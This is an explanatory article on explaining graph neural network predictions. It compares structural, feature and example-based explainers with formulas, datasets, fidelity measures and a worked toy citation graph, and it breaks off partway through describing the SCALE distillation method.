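# Combining structural, feature and example-based explanations of graph neural networks

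## Graph neural networks and what it means to explain one

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that makes predictions from a graph, which is a set of nodes (such as people, atoms or documents) and the edges that link them. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) lists healthcare, drug design, product recommendation and fraud detection among the uses of GNNs. People in these fields often need more than a prediction. For example, a chemist who is told that a molecule is toxic wants to know which part of the molecule the prediction is based on. An explainer is a method that tries to show what a prediction is based on. Some explainers mark a part of the graph, some score the attributes of the nodes, and some point to similar cases. Combining explanations means giving a user more than one of these kinds of explanation for the same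 model.

### How a GNN computes a prediction

A graph neural network takes node features and edges as input. Each node's features are a list of numbers, which might record which words occur in a document or which element an atom is. The edges are usually given as an adjacency matrix, a square table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 everywhere else.

From these the network computes a vector for each node, the node's embedding, by message passing. A node's first vector is simply its features. In each round the network computes a message from every neighbour of the node, adds the messages up, and combines the sum with the node's old vector to get a new one. Condensed into one line, the rule that *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gives for a round is

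$$h_v'=U\Big(h_v,\ \sum_{u\in N(v)} M(h_v,\,h_u,\,e_{uv})\Big)$$

Here $h_v$ is the vector of node $v$ before the round and $h_v'$ its vector afterwards, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{uv}$ holds any features of the edge, such as the type of a chemical bond. The function $M$ computes the messages and $U$ does the combining. Training adjusts both, and they can differ from round to round. After one round a node's vector reflects its direct neighbours, and after two rounds it also reflects their neighbours. In *GNNExplainer*, Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) call the region that feeds into a node its computation graph and point out that this region, with its features, fully determines the prediction for the node, so an explainer needs nothing outside it. When the prediction concerns a whole graph, a final step called the readout merges all the node vectors into one.

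GNN designs differ largely in how much each neighbour counts. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), the design that Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced, a fixed rule decides. Written for a single node $i$, one round is

$$h_i'=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in N(i)\cup\{i\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\,W h_j\Big)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of $i$ plus one (each node also counts as its own neighbour), $W$ is a matrix of trained weights and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. Take a node with three neighbours. A neighbour that also has three gets the weight $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 4}$, or 1/4. A neighbour with 99 gets $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 100}$, or 1/20. The features of the two neighbours make no difference to these weights.

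A graph attention network (GAT) learns the weights instead. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, compute a score for each linked pair from the vectors of both nodes and then rescale the scores so that they sum to 1 over the neighbourhood:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k\in N(i)\cup\{i\}}\exp(e_{ik})},\qquad e_{ij}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a^{\top}[W h_i \,\|\, W h_j]\big)$$

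The bars join the two vectors end to end, $a$ is a trained vector, and LeakyReLU multiplies negative values by 0.2. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ replaces $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, so two neighbours with the same number of links can get very different weights, depending on their features.

### The tasks and the test data

In node classification, the network assigns a class to each node of one large graph. The standard example is Cora, a graph of 2,708 scientific papers joined by 5,429 citation links. Each paper has 1,433 features, which record the words in it, and belongs to one of seven subject classes. Kipf and Welling trained their network on the labels of only 20 papers per class, though it had access to the words and links of all the papers. Another example is a graph of Amazon reviewers, where each node is a reviewer and the network sorts them into classes such as honest and fraudulent.

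Graph classification assigns one label to a whole graph. In Mutag, each graph is a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and the label records whether the molecule causes mutations in a bacterium. Papers use the name MUTAG for two different datasets. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) lists MUTAG, with 188 molecules, separately from Mutagenicity, with 4,337, but Ying and colleagues call the larger dataset MUTAG, as do Kakkad and colleagues. Researchers like to use molecules because chemistry gives some idea of what a good explanation should contain. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, mention carbon rings and NO₂ groups, both of which may lead to mutations.

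Nobody can write down the correct explanation for Cora, so researchers also build graphs in which they decide what it is. To make BA-Shapes, Ying and colleagues started with a random graph of 300 nodes grown by the Barabási-Albert (BA) rule. Under this rule, new nodes attach mostly to nodes that already have many links. They then attached 80 "houses" of five nodes each, a square with a triangular roof, and added some random edges. The network has to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as not part of one. Since the house determines the label, it counts as the correct explanation, and an explainer scores well if it ranks the edges of the house above the rest. This assumes that the trained network relies on the house, which is open to doubt.

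*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced BA-2motifs, which applies the same idea to graph classification. Yuan and colleagues count 800 graphs in the dataset, but the version in current use has 1,000. Each graph has about 25 nodes. Half the graphs contain a ring of five nodes and half contain a house, which is the same ring with one extra edge across it. The network has to tell the two kinds of graph apart.

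Accuracy on these data depends heavily on the choice of network. In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024), a GCN classified 97% of BA-2motifs graphs correctly and a GAT 41%, which is no better than guessing. This is probably because every node starts with the same features, as Yuan and colleagues describe the data. A GAT takes a weighted average of these identical vectors, with weights that sum to 1, so every node gets the same vector back, whatever its links. The weights in a GCN depend on how many links each node has, so its vectors reflect the shape of the graph. If an explainer run on that GAT failed to find the house, the failure would not show a flaw in the explainer.

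### Why graphs are harder to explain than tables or images

An explainer can replace one column in a table of loan applicants with neutral values and measure how the prediction changes. Much the same test works on patches of pixels in an image. In a graph, the features of other nodes affect the prediction only through edges, so this kind of test no longer isolates one cause.

Suppose a Cora paper has three neighbours, and a word in one of them pushes the prediction towards a certain class. The word affects the prediction only while the link exists. Deleting the link removes all 1,433 of that neighbour's features at once. It also changes the weights of the remaining neighbours. In a GCN, $d_i$ falls from 4 to 3, so the weight of a neighbour with $d_j=4$ rises from 0.25 to about 0.29. The link's score and the word's score therefore overlap, and adding them would count some of the influence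 twice.

Edges also interact. Ying and colleagues describe an edge that matters only when another path exists to close a cycle. The edge and the path predict the label together, which a sum of separate contributions cannot express. Checking every combination is feasible only for tiny graphs, because a graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ possible sets of edges. For an average BA-2motifs graph, that is more than 30 million.

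Many explainers therefore learn a mask, a set of numbers, usually between 0 and 1, that weakens or removes edges or features before the network runs again. The explainer adjusts the numbers until a small part of the input preserves the prediction. Images are also easier to mask than graphs, because a dimmed pixel is still a valid pixel. An adjacency matrix holds only zeros and ones, and Yuan and colleagues warn that values in between may introduce new meaning or noise into the graph. They add that people find graphs less intuitive to read than images. Most people can recognise a dog's ear in a highlighted patch of a photograph, but recognising a functional group in a molecule requires knowledge of chemistry.

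Researchers disagree about whether explanations should include features. Ying and colleagues hold that an explainer should cover both structure and features when both are available. Luo and colleagues left features out of their method because they considered explaining them in a GNN similar to explaining them in any other network. Leaving them out is reasonable for BA-2motifs, where the features carry no information, but harder to accept for Cora, where much of the evidence consists of words in neighbouring papers.

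### Kinds of explanation

Suppose a GNN has put a Cora paper in the class "neural networks". A structural explanation gives the nodes, edges or subgraph on which the prediction depends, according to the explainer, such as four of the paper's thirty citations. A feature explanation scores how much each attribute counted for or against the prediction, so the word "backpropagation" might get a high positive score and "genome" a negative one. An example-based explanation shows other cases, usually from the training data, that are similar or contrasting in the model's representation. It might show two training papers whose embeddings lie close to this paper's, and perhaps a near neighbour from another class.

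Structural explanations come in two kinds, which are easy to confuse. In the conference tutorial *GNN Explainers 2.0*, Khan, Ke and colleagues define a factual explanation as a subgraph that is sufficient for the network's prediction, and a counterfactual explanation as one that is necessary for it. Let $Y(G)$ be the label the network predicts for a graph $G$. A subgraph $S$ is sufficient if the network predicts the same label from $S$ alone, $Y(S)=Y(G)$. It is necessary if removing it changes the label, $Y(G\setminus S)\neq Y(G)$. Both definitions must also require $S$ to be small, because the whole graph is always sufficient for its own prediction.

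Part of a graph can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose a network labels a molecule mutagenic whenever it contains at least one NO₂ group. In a molecule with two such groups, either one is sufficient for the label, but neither is necessary on its own, because the label changes only if both are removed. Now suppose the network requires both a carbon ring and an NO₂ group. In a molecule with one of each, both are necessary, but neither is sufficient alone. Two explainers could therefore highlight different atoms in the same molecule and both be right.

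*Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (Chen, Amara and colleagues, 2023) defines the counterfactual a little differently, as a graph that is as close as possible to the original but gets a different label. The explanation is then the altered graph rather than the part removed, and the alteration may also add edges. This matters to a user who wants to know what would have to change, because the answer may be a missing link.

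The explanations so far have each concerned a single prediction. A whole-model explanation describes what the network responds to in general. Chen and colleagues define one for a given class as a distinctive pattern that commonly appears in the graphs the network puts in that class and gets the same label on its own. This saves people from inspecting thousands of separate explanations. However, Yuan and colleagues point out that a generated pattern may not exist in any real graph.

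Explainers also differ in when they produce an explanation. A post-hoc explainer does so for a network that is already trained, and leaves the network unchanged. A self-explaining model does so as part of its own computation. Kakkad and colleagues describe the usual design, in which one module picks a subgraph, another predicts the label from only that subgraph, and the two are trained together. They note that post-hoc methods may pick out features that only happen to correlate with the task, and that although self-explaining models are clearer, their clarity often comes with less accurate predictions.

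It is not always clear which models count as self-explaining. Khan and colleagues include graph attention networks because the learned weights show how much each neighbour counted. Ying and colleagues had earlier objected that an edge has the same attention weights whichever node's prediction one wants to explain, although the edge may be essential to one node's label and irrelevant to another's. The objection seems sound for node classification. The weights describe one step in the computation, and a user still has to work out how that step affected a particular prediction.

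### Measuring fidelity

Researchers test sufficiency and necessity by degrees, with a pair of measures called fidelity. In the version that Yuan and colleagues give, $f(G_i)_{y_i}$ is the probability that the network assigns to its original prediction $y_i$ for graph $i$, and the mask $m_i$ has a 1 for every part of the graph in the explanation and a 0 for the rest. Then $G_i^{1-m_i}$ is the graph without the explanation, and $G_i^{m_i}$ is the explanation alone. Over $N$ graphs,

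$$\text{Fidelity}^{+}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{y_i}-f(G_i^{1-m_i})_{y_i}\Big)$$

$$\text{Fidelity}^{-}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{y_i}-f(G_i^{m_i})_{y_i}\Big)$$

Suppose the network gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic. Without the highlighted atoms, the probability drops to 0.30, so Fidelity+ is 0.60. With only the highlighted atoms, it is 0.85, so Fidelity− is 0.05. A high Fidelity+ indicates that the explanation was necessary, and a low Fidelity− indicates that it was sufficient. For the molecule with two interchangeable NO₂ groups, an explanation that marks only one of them would score close to zero on both measures, indicating that it was sufficient but not necessary.

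A coarser variant counts how often the predicted label becomes wrong instead of measuring how far the probability falls. Kakkad and colleagues use "fidelity", without a plus or minus sign, for a keep-only measure where lower is better, so "high fidelity" can mean opposite things in different papers.

The scores also depend on the data and on how much of the graph the explanation covers. Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing explainers at equal sparsity, the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out. At a sparsity of 0.7, they found that a random selection reached a Fidelity+ of 0.49 on BA-2motifs, a set of synthetic graphs, and 0.12 on BBBP. In BBBP, the graphs are molecules, which the network classifies by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain. An explainer that scored 0.5 would therefore be far better than random selection on BBBP but barely better on BA-2motifs.

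In *INGREX*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) criticize existing methods for providing only simple explanations, and offer an interactive framework in response. Such systems are based on the view that different kinds of explanation answer different questions, so users need several at once to test their ideas about a model. The rival view is that one well-designed explanation, or a model built to explain itself, would serve users better.

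## The case for several methods: each kind of explanation answers a different question

Bui and colleagues wanted their INGREX framework to show that there is "no silver bullet" for explaining GNNs. They infer that using several methods lets users confirm hypotheses they already hold and draw insights from the explanations. This is a practical claim, whereas the "no free lunch" result for explanation methods is a theorem. They do not spell out their reasoning, but it seems to need three premises: the kinds of explanation answer different questions, answering one question does not answer another, and users need answers to more than one.

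Other researchers agree that the questions differ. Yuan and colleagues distinguish explainers by what the explainers identify, such as important edges, nodes or node features, or the graph patterns that most strongly produce a class. They also suggest combining explanations of single predictions with explanations of the whole model. Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *GraphLIME*, proposed a method for features alone because they thought GNNExplainer mainly finds structure. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, write that methods for finding a relevant subgraph and methods for finding the smallest change that alters the prediction are "solving fundamentally different problems".

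### A toy graph

A small example makes it possible to check these premises by hand. Paper T has a weight of 0 for the word "neural" and 3 for the word "proof". Three other papers, A, B and C, each have the weights (2, 0). Each of them shares a link with T and has no other links. A very simple network takes "neural" minus "proof" for a paper and for each of its neighbours, and averages the results. A score above 0.3 puts the paper in the class "Neural Networks", and any other score puts it in "Theory". T contributes −3 and each neighbour contributes 2, so

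$$\text{score}(T)=\frac{-3+2+2+2}{4}=0.75$$

and the class is "Neural Networks". With one link deleted the score is 1/3, or about 0.33, and the class holds. With two deleted it is −0.5, and the class flips. Any two links are therefore sufficient, and no single link is necessary. There are three equally good two-link explanations: A and B, A and C, or B and C.

The four papers together have 6 units of "neural" and 3 of "proof". Averaged over the four papers, "neural" adds 1.5 to T's score and "proof" subtracts 0.75. The averaged weights (1.5, 0.75) are also the network's embedding of T. Suppose the closest training paper has the embedding (1.6, 0.8) and also belongs to "Neural Networks". A user could then learn any of four true things: that two links are enough for the class, that two deletions would change it, that "neural" outweighed "proof", or that T resembles a known paper on neural networks.

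### Methods that explain structure

GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, searches for a small subgraph $G_S$ and a small set of features $F$ that leave as little doubt as possible about the prediction:

$$\max_{G_S,F}\ MI\big(Y,(G_S,F)\big)=H(Y)-H\big(Y\mid G=G_S,\ X=X_S^F\big)$$

Here $Y$ is the predicted label, $X_S^F$ holds the selected features of the nodes in $G_S$, $MI$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(Y)$ is constant during the search because the network's weights are fixed, so the explainer only has to minimise the uncertainty that remains when the network runs on just the selected subgraph and features.

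GNNExplainer learns a mask with one value per edge. Gradient descent adjusts these values to make the original prediction more probable. One penalty discourages large masks, and another pushes the values towards 0 or 1. The method then drops the edges with low values and returns the rest.

The penalties matter even for T. If the mask values of its three links add up to $s$, and the network takes a weighted average, the score is $(2s-3)/(s+1)$, which exceeds 0.3 once $s$ passes about 1.94. Three links at 0.65 each would be enough, although in a real graph a citation is either present or absent. The penalty on in-between values pushes the mask towards one of the three pairs, and the random starting values determine which one. The user might see A and B, with no sign that C would have worked just as well. Ying and colleagues also acknowledge that their derivation assumes a convex objective,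 one with a single valley, and that neural networks violate this assumption. They rely on the observation that the search often ends in a good local minimum.

GNNExplainer learns a feature mask at the same time, with one value per feature for all the nodes in the subgraph. Setting a feature to zero could hide its importance, since zero may be informative, so the method replaces masked features with values drawn at random from the data. For T, the mask would keep "neural" and probably drop "proof", because the class does not depend on "proof" staying at its current value. The user would then not learn that "proof" counted against the class.

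GNNExplainer has to repeat its search for every prediction. PGExplainer, the method of Luo and colleagues, trains one small network that produces the edge masks for all of them. In node classification, the score for the link between $i$ and $j$ when explaining node $v$ is

$$\omega_{ij}=\mathrm{MLP}_{\Psi}\big([z_i;\,z_j;\,z_v]\big)$$

where $z_i$, $z_j$ and $z_v$ are embeddings from the GNN, MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network, and every link shares the weights $\Psi$. A higher $\omega_{ij}$ gives the link a higher probability of belonging to the explanation. During training, PGExplainer draws random masks from these probabilities:

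$$\hat e_{ij}=\sigma\big((\log\varepsilon-\log(1-\varepsilon)+\omega_{ij})/\tau\big)$$

The random number $\varepsilon$ lies between 0 and 1, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps the result in the same range. A low "temperature" $\tau$ pushes the result towards 0 or 1. The GNN runs on the masked graphs, and training adjusts $\Psi$ to keep the GNN's predictions close to its original ones. Explaining a new case then takes a single pass through the small network. Luo and colleagues measured up to 108 times the speed of GNNExplainer, not counting the time needed to train PGExplainer.

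A, B and C have identical embeddings, so PGExplainer gives their links to T identical scores and cannot choose between them. It also assumes, as *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) sets out, that edges enter the explanation independently of one another, but T's class requires two links at once. If each link has a probability of 2/3, the explanation contains two links on average, but about 26% of random draws contain fewer than two and lose the class.

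On one mutagenic molecule, GNNExplainer marked the carbon rings and part of an NO₂ group, while PGExplainer marked both NO₂ groups. Luo and colleagues count this in PGExplainer's favour because carbon rings occur in molecules of both classes. That is a good reason if the user wants to know what distinguishes mutagenic molecules in general, but it does not show that the network could have classified this molecule without using the rings.

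CF-GNNExplainer looks for the fewest edge deletions that change the class. Lucic and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb 1\big[f(v)=f(\bar v)\big]\cdot \mathcal L_{NLL}\big(f(v),g(\bar v)\big)+\beta\, d(v,\bar v)$$

where $\bar v$ is the node $v$ after some deletions, $f$ gives the network's prediction and $g$ is the same network with an adjustable mask on the edges. $\mathcal L_{NLL}$ is small when $g$ still favours the original class, so the minus sign rewards moving away from it. The bracket equals 1 while the class is unchanged and 0 once it flips, after which only the number of deletions $d$ matters. The mask starts with every edge in place, and the method deletes an edge when its value falls below 0.5. It runs for a fixed number of rounds (500 in the experiments) and returns the smallest set of deletions that flipped the class. The user does not have to choose the size of the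 explanation in advance, as GNNExplainer requires.

For T the correct answer is two deletions, but the procedure as described would return three. All the links start with the same value, and A, B and C are interchangeable, so the values fall together and cross the threshold in the same round. Exact ties like this are rare in real graphs, but a method can still give the wrong answer to a clearly defined question.

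Allowing only deletions also limits the answer. Linking T to a paper with the weights (0, 3) would lower T's score to 0, so one addition would do what otherwise takes two deletions. *ATEX-CF* (2026), which combines both kinds of edit, describes additions as a complement for cases where deletions fail. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) argues that explanations larger than the input graph can offer useful insights.

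Highlighted links also don't show why the neighbours affected the prediction. Someone who sees T's links to A and B highlighted cannot tell whether the word "neural" mattered or whether the network only checks that a paper has at least two neighbours.

### Methods that explain features

The simplest feature score is a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. In the toy network, raising "neural" by 1 in any of the four papers raises T's score by 1/4. The gradient is therefore the same for T, which has no "neural", and for A, which has 2. Yuan and colleagues point out that gradients measure sensitivity rather than importance, and that they can be close to zero where the output has levelled off, even for inputs that did much to produce it. Multiplying each gradient by the value of the input gives the contributions of 1.5 and −0.75.

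Gradients work less well for links because a gradient describes a very small change, whereas a link is either present or absent. This is one reason Ying and colleagues consider gradient methods unsuitable for graphs. At T's full score, the gradient for one link is about 0.31, but deleting a link lowers the score by 0.42, deleting another lowers it by 0.83, and deleting the last lowers it by 2.5. The drops grow because each remaining link has a larger share in the average.

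Integrated gradients, a method from outside graph learning, adds up the gradients along a route from a reference input, or base-point, $b$ to the actual input $x$:

$$IG(x,b)=(x-b)\odot\int_0^1\nabla f\big(tx+(1-t)b\big)\,dt$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each feature's difference from the base-point is multiplied by that feature's average gradient. The scores sum to $f(x)-f(b)$, so they account for the whole difference between the two outputs. With all-zero papers as the base-point, T's word scores are again 1.5 and −0.75. If the base-point instead gives every paper the weights (1, 1), "neural" gets 0.5 and "proof" gets 0.25, so "proof" appears to count in favour of "Neural Networks". This happens because A, B and C contain less of "proof" than the base-point papers. Both sets of scores are correct, but they compare T with different base-points.

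Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, object that a straight line from zero to the actual features ignores the graph. Their version moves from node to node along the shortest paths $\gamma$ between a base node $b$ and the node $x$. For feature $j$ it computes

$$\sum_{\gamma}\frac{1}{|\gamma|}\sum_i\big[X(\gamma_{i+1})-X(\gamma_i)\big]_j\,\frac{\partial F(X(\gamma_i),A)}{\partial x_j}$$

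Each step multiplies the change in the feature between two neighbouring nodes by the gradient at the node where the step begins. The base node is one of the nodes farthest from $x$, selected by an entropy measure based on the number of links along the paths. The paper describes the choice of base node as an open problem.

On the toy graph, a path from A to T has a single step, in which "neural" falls from 2 to 0 and "proof" rises from 0 to 3. Because more "neural" raises the score and more "proof" lowers it, both words receive negative scores. These scores show that both words make T look less like a neural-networks paper than A, but they don't give a user any reasons for T's class.

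GraphLIME answers yet another question about features. Huang and colleagues collect all nodes within a few links of the target and look for the features that vary together with the network's predictions. For each feature $k$ they build a table $\bar K^{(k)}$ that records how similar each pair of nodes is in that feature. Another table, $\bar L$, records how similar the predictions are. They then solve

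$$\min_{\beta\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\Big\|\bar L-\sum_k\beta_k\bar K^{(k)}\Big\|_F^2+\rho\,\|\beta\|_1$$

A feature gets a large weight $\beta_k$ if nodes that are alike in that feature also have similar predictions. The last term pushes most weights to zero, and the features with the highest weights form the explanation. *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (2023) says that GraphLIME gives stable results because this objective is convex, which lets the search find a global optimum.

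A convex objective can still have many equally good solutions. The network gives A, B and C a score of −0.5 each, since each has T as its only neighbour. The two words and the predictions therefore all separate T from the other three papers. After GraphLIME's normalisation the three tables are identical, so any division of the weight between "neural" and "proof" fits equally well. The weights also have no sign. In this neighbourhood, the papers with more "neural" have lower scores, although "neural" raised the score of T. Four papers are far too few to test GraphLIME fairly, but they show that a word's association with nearby predictions can differ from its contribution to one prediction.

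Word scores don't show where the words are. T's weight for "neural" is zero, but a score of 1.5 for the word might suggest that T uses it.

### Methods that explain by example

One way to choose examples is to pick the training cases with the closest embeddings. For T, the paper at (1.6, 0.8) is about 0.11 away. A contrasting example might be a "Theory" paper at (1.2, 1.0), which is about 0.39 away and scores 0.2, just below the cut-off. Bui and colleagues, who find examples by similarity search, wrote in 2022 that they knew of no other example-based methods for GNNs, but Lucic and colleagues had cited one by Faber and others in 2021.

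A user cannot tell from the similarity of two papers' embeddings what caused it. The paper at (1.6, 0.8) might have no links, in which case its embedding would come entirely from its own text. A user who reads it beside T might conclude that both papers use the word "neural".

The most similar training paper is also not necessarily the one that did most to shape the prediction. Influence functions estimate what would change if a training case had been absent, without training the network again. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, give the standard formula, which Koh and Liang derived for models with a convex objective:

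$$f(\theta_{-i})-f(\theta^*)\approx\frac1N\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal L(x_i,y_i,\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the trained weights, $\theta_{-i}$ the weights without case $i$, $N$ the number of training cases and $f$ the output of interest. The rightmost factor measures how strongly the case pulled on the weights during training. $H$ describes the curvature of the training objective, which determines how far the weights move without that pull. $\nabla f$ converts this movement into a change in the output. The paper at (1.6, 0.8) has a score of 0.8, well above the cut-off. In most classifiers, such a clear and correctly labelled case exerts little pull, so removing it would change the output little. Removing a less similar paper close to the cut-off could change it more.

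Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* that removing a training node from a graph removes its edges as well as its own term in the training objective, which also alters the embeddings of other training nodes. They treat each altered node as one training case replaced by another with the same label. Their derivation covers simple graph convolution, a GCN without the non-linear steps, whose training objective is convex. They also prove an error bound that is tighter when the removal changes embeddings only a little. The estimates are therefore probably least reliable for highly connected nodes, which may be the ones a user most wants to know about.

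Ordinary GNNs have non-convex objectives, and Heo and colleagues explain that the result of retraining such a network can depend more on the random starting weights than on the omitted training case. Their influence function estimates a shift that stays close to the network's current weights. For edge edits, they also separate the effect into a change in the weights and a change in the messages that reach the node. They note that earlier influence functions for GNNs missed the change in messages.

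The difference is clear if A is one of the training papers. Removing A lowers T's score from 0.75 to 0.33 even before retraining, because T loses a link. Suppose that retraining without A also moves the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.35. T's score is now below the cut-off, so T changes class. If we estimated only the effect of the changed weights, we would compare the old score of 0.75 with the new cut-off and wrongly conclude that T keeps its class.

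### Can one answer be derived from another?

Small changes to the toy graph show that these answers can change independently of one another. In the table below, T always keeps the weights (0, 3) and the class "Neural Networks".

| Neighbours of T | Fewest links sufficient for the class | Fewest deletions that flip it | Contribution of "neural" | Contribution of "proof" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C: (2, 0) each | 2 | 2 | +1.5 | −0.75 |
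| A: (6, 0); B and C: (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | +1.5 | −0.75 |
| A, B and C: (3, 1) each | 2 | 2 | +2.25 | −1.5 |
| A, B, C and D: (2, 0) each | 2 | 3 | +1.6 | −0.6 |

When A holds all the weight for "neural", the word scores and the embedding are the same as in the original graph, and so is the nearest training paper, but the prediction now depends entirely on one link. When each neighbour has the weights (3, 1), the answers about links stay the same while the word scores change. When T has a fourth neighbour, two links are still sufficient, but flipping the class takes three deletions. A reader therefore can't reliably infer the rest of a row from one entry. Someone with access to the network could compute every entry, so the premise is about the explanations a user receives, not about what can be known about the model.

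Lucic and colleagues offer experimental evidence of the same kind. They deleted the subgraphs that GNNExplainer had marked as important and checked whether the predicted class changed. They tested this on BA-Shapes and two similar synthetic graphs in which rings or grids are attached to a tree. When GNNExplainer marked as many edges as the planted pattern contains, 35% to 82% of the predictions did not change. With CF-GNNExplainer, 7% to 39% did not change, even though it deleted fewer than three edges on average.

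These figures give the premise only limited support, because the experiment cannot separate two possible causes. The result could mean that GNNExplainer's subgraphs are sufficient without being necessary, which would show that the questions differ, but GNNExplainer may also have marked the wrong edges. On the same experiment's accuracy measure, which checks whether the deleted edges belong to the planted pattern, it scored between 24% and 74%, against at least 94% for CF-GNNExplainer. The toy graph shows more clearly that the questions differ, because all of its answers are exact.

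### From different questions to several methods

A user needs several methods only if they have several of the questions those methods answer. Lucic and colleagues describe a chemist whose candidate drug, according to the network, lacks a desired property. The chemist wants the smallest change that would give the molecule that property, and a counterfactual explanation addresses that need. Word scores or similar molecules might interest the chemist, but the task does not require them. Bui and colleagues intend INGREX for developers who look for faults and experts who check hypotheses. They demonstrate the framework in three scenarios but do not study which questions these users have.

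Testing some hypotheses takes more than one kind of explanation. Suppose a user suspects that T's class comes from the words in neighbouring papers rather than from T's own text. Deleting links shows that the neighbours matter, but the result would look the same if the network only counted links. The word scores show that "neural" matters, but not in which paper. Together with T's own weights, the two results support the suspicion.

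Even in this example, a single explanation that scores each word in each paper would be enough. It gives +0.5 for "neural" in each of A, B and C, and −0.75 for "proof" in T. One method can therefore sometimes give several answers. GNNExplainer returns both links and features from one search, and other explainers combine sufficiency and necessity in a single objective.

A method designed to answer a particular question, such as which features mattered, may not answer it correctly. Simpson and colleagues tested integrated gradients by setting the features of the nodes it identified as important to zero. With a base-point of zero, the method had negative fidelity on all four of their synthetic datasets, meaning that the network became more confident in its prediction after this change. Their graph-based version had positive fidelity throughout, but on Cora and two other citation datasets the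 probability fell by less than 0.02, and on Cora ordinary integrated gradients with a randomly perturbed base-point did slightly better. On the synthetic graphs, the overlap between the graph-based version's explanations and the correct ones was between 0.10 and 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Comparisons between methods can also be biased toward one of them. Huang and colleagues marked 30% of the features in Cora as untrustworthy and simulated users who had to decide which predictions to trust. With ten features per explanation, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95% for GraphLIME and 78% for GNNExplainer. But the simulated users followed a different rule for each method. With GNNExplainer, they rejected a prediction if the explanation contained any untrustworthy feature, whereas with GraphLIME they rejected it only if removing such features changed the output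 of a simple linear model. Ten features chosen at random would include at least one untrustworthy feature about 97% of the time, so the rule for GNNExplainer was much stricter.

A list of features may also be too uninformative to use. In *Reimagining GNN Explanations with ideas from Tabular Data*, Singh, Nayak K and Ganesan (2021) list the ten features that GNNExplainer ranked highest for a predicted link between two people. The scores ranged only from 0.164 to 0.152, and "cause of death" came fourth, just behind "religion". They find GNNExplainer's subgraphs hard for end users to understand and suggest showing a graph together with a logical rule. The rule would help with that difficulty, but the feature scores would still barely differ.

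Each added method can also introduce errors. If four methods were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, all four would be right for only about 66% of predictions. For the remaining third, the user would see at least one wrong explanation, usually without knowing which.

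## Systems that offer several explanations of the same model

INGREX takes most of its explanations from SCALE, a method the same team had published two weeks earlier, rather than running a set of published explainers side by side. In *Toward Multiple Specialty Learners for Explaining GNNs via Online Knowledge Distillation*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) argue that building one explainer for everything that happens in a graph would be too complicated. SCALE instead trains several student models, each copying one aspect of the GNN, and then explains the students. In *Enhancing Explainability of Graph Neural Networks Through Conceptual and Structural Analyses*, Bui (2024) gives the fullest account of the method and adds a user study.

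### Training the students

A student model usually starts learning after its teacher has finished. In SCALE they train together. In each pass through the data, the GNN learns from the true labels, and each student then learns from both the true labels and the GNN's current outputs. The students' errors do not feed back into the GNN. Each student minimises

$$\mathcal L_s=\mathcal L_{ce}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{sce}$$

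$$\mathcal L_{ce}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\cdot\log\mathrm{softmax}(z_i^s),\qquad \mathcal L_{sce}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{z_i^t}{\tau}\Big)\cdot\log\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{z_i^s}{\tau}\Big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the true label of case $i$, $z_i^s$ and $z_i^t$ are the raw outputs of the student and the teacher, and softmax turns raw outputs into probabilities. The first term penalises the student for differing from the true label, and the second for differing from the GNN. Dividing the raw outputs by the temperature $\tau$, which Bui and colleagues set to 2, makes the probabilities more even. For example, if the GNN's raw outputs for two classes are 2 and 0, the probabilities change from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.73 and 0.27, so the student can learn more about how close the second class was to the first.

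The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the GNN's outputs count relative to the true labels. Bui and colleagues used 4 for graph classification but 0.1 for node classification, where the true labels therefore have ten times the weight of the GNN's outputs.

SCALE has two students, a second GNN with adjustable edge weights and an MLP that uses a node's features but no edges. Training time and memory grow with the number of students, so training with two students takes about three times as much of both as training the GNN alone. But SCALE needs no further training when a user asks for an explanation.

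### How SCALE produces each explanation

For graph predictions, SCALE learns a mask over the edges. A small network reads the GNN's embeddings of the two nodes that an edge connects and gives the edge a value between 0 and 1:

$$m_{ij}=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\mathrm{MLP}([h_i,h_j])\big),\qquad H'=\sigma\big((A\odot M)HW\big)$$

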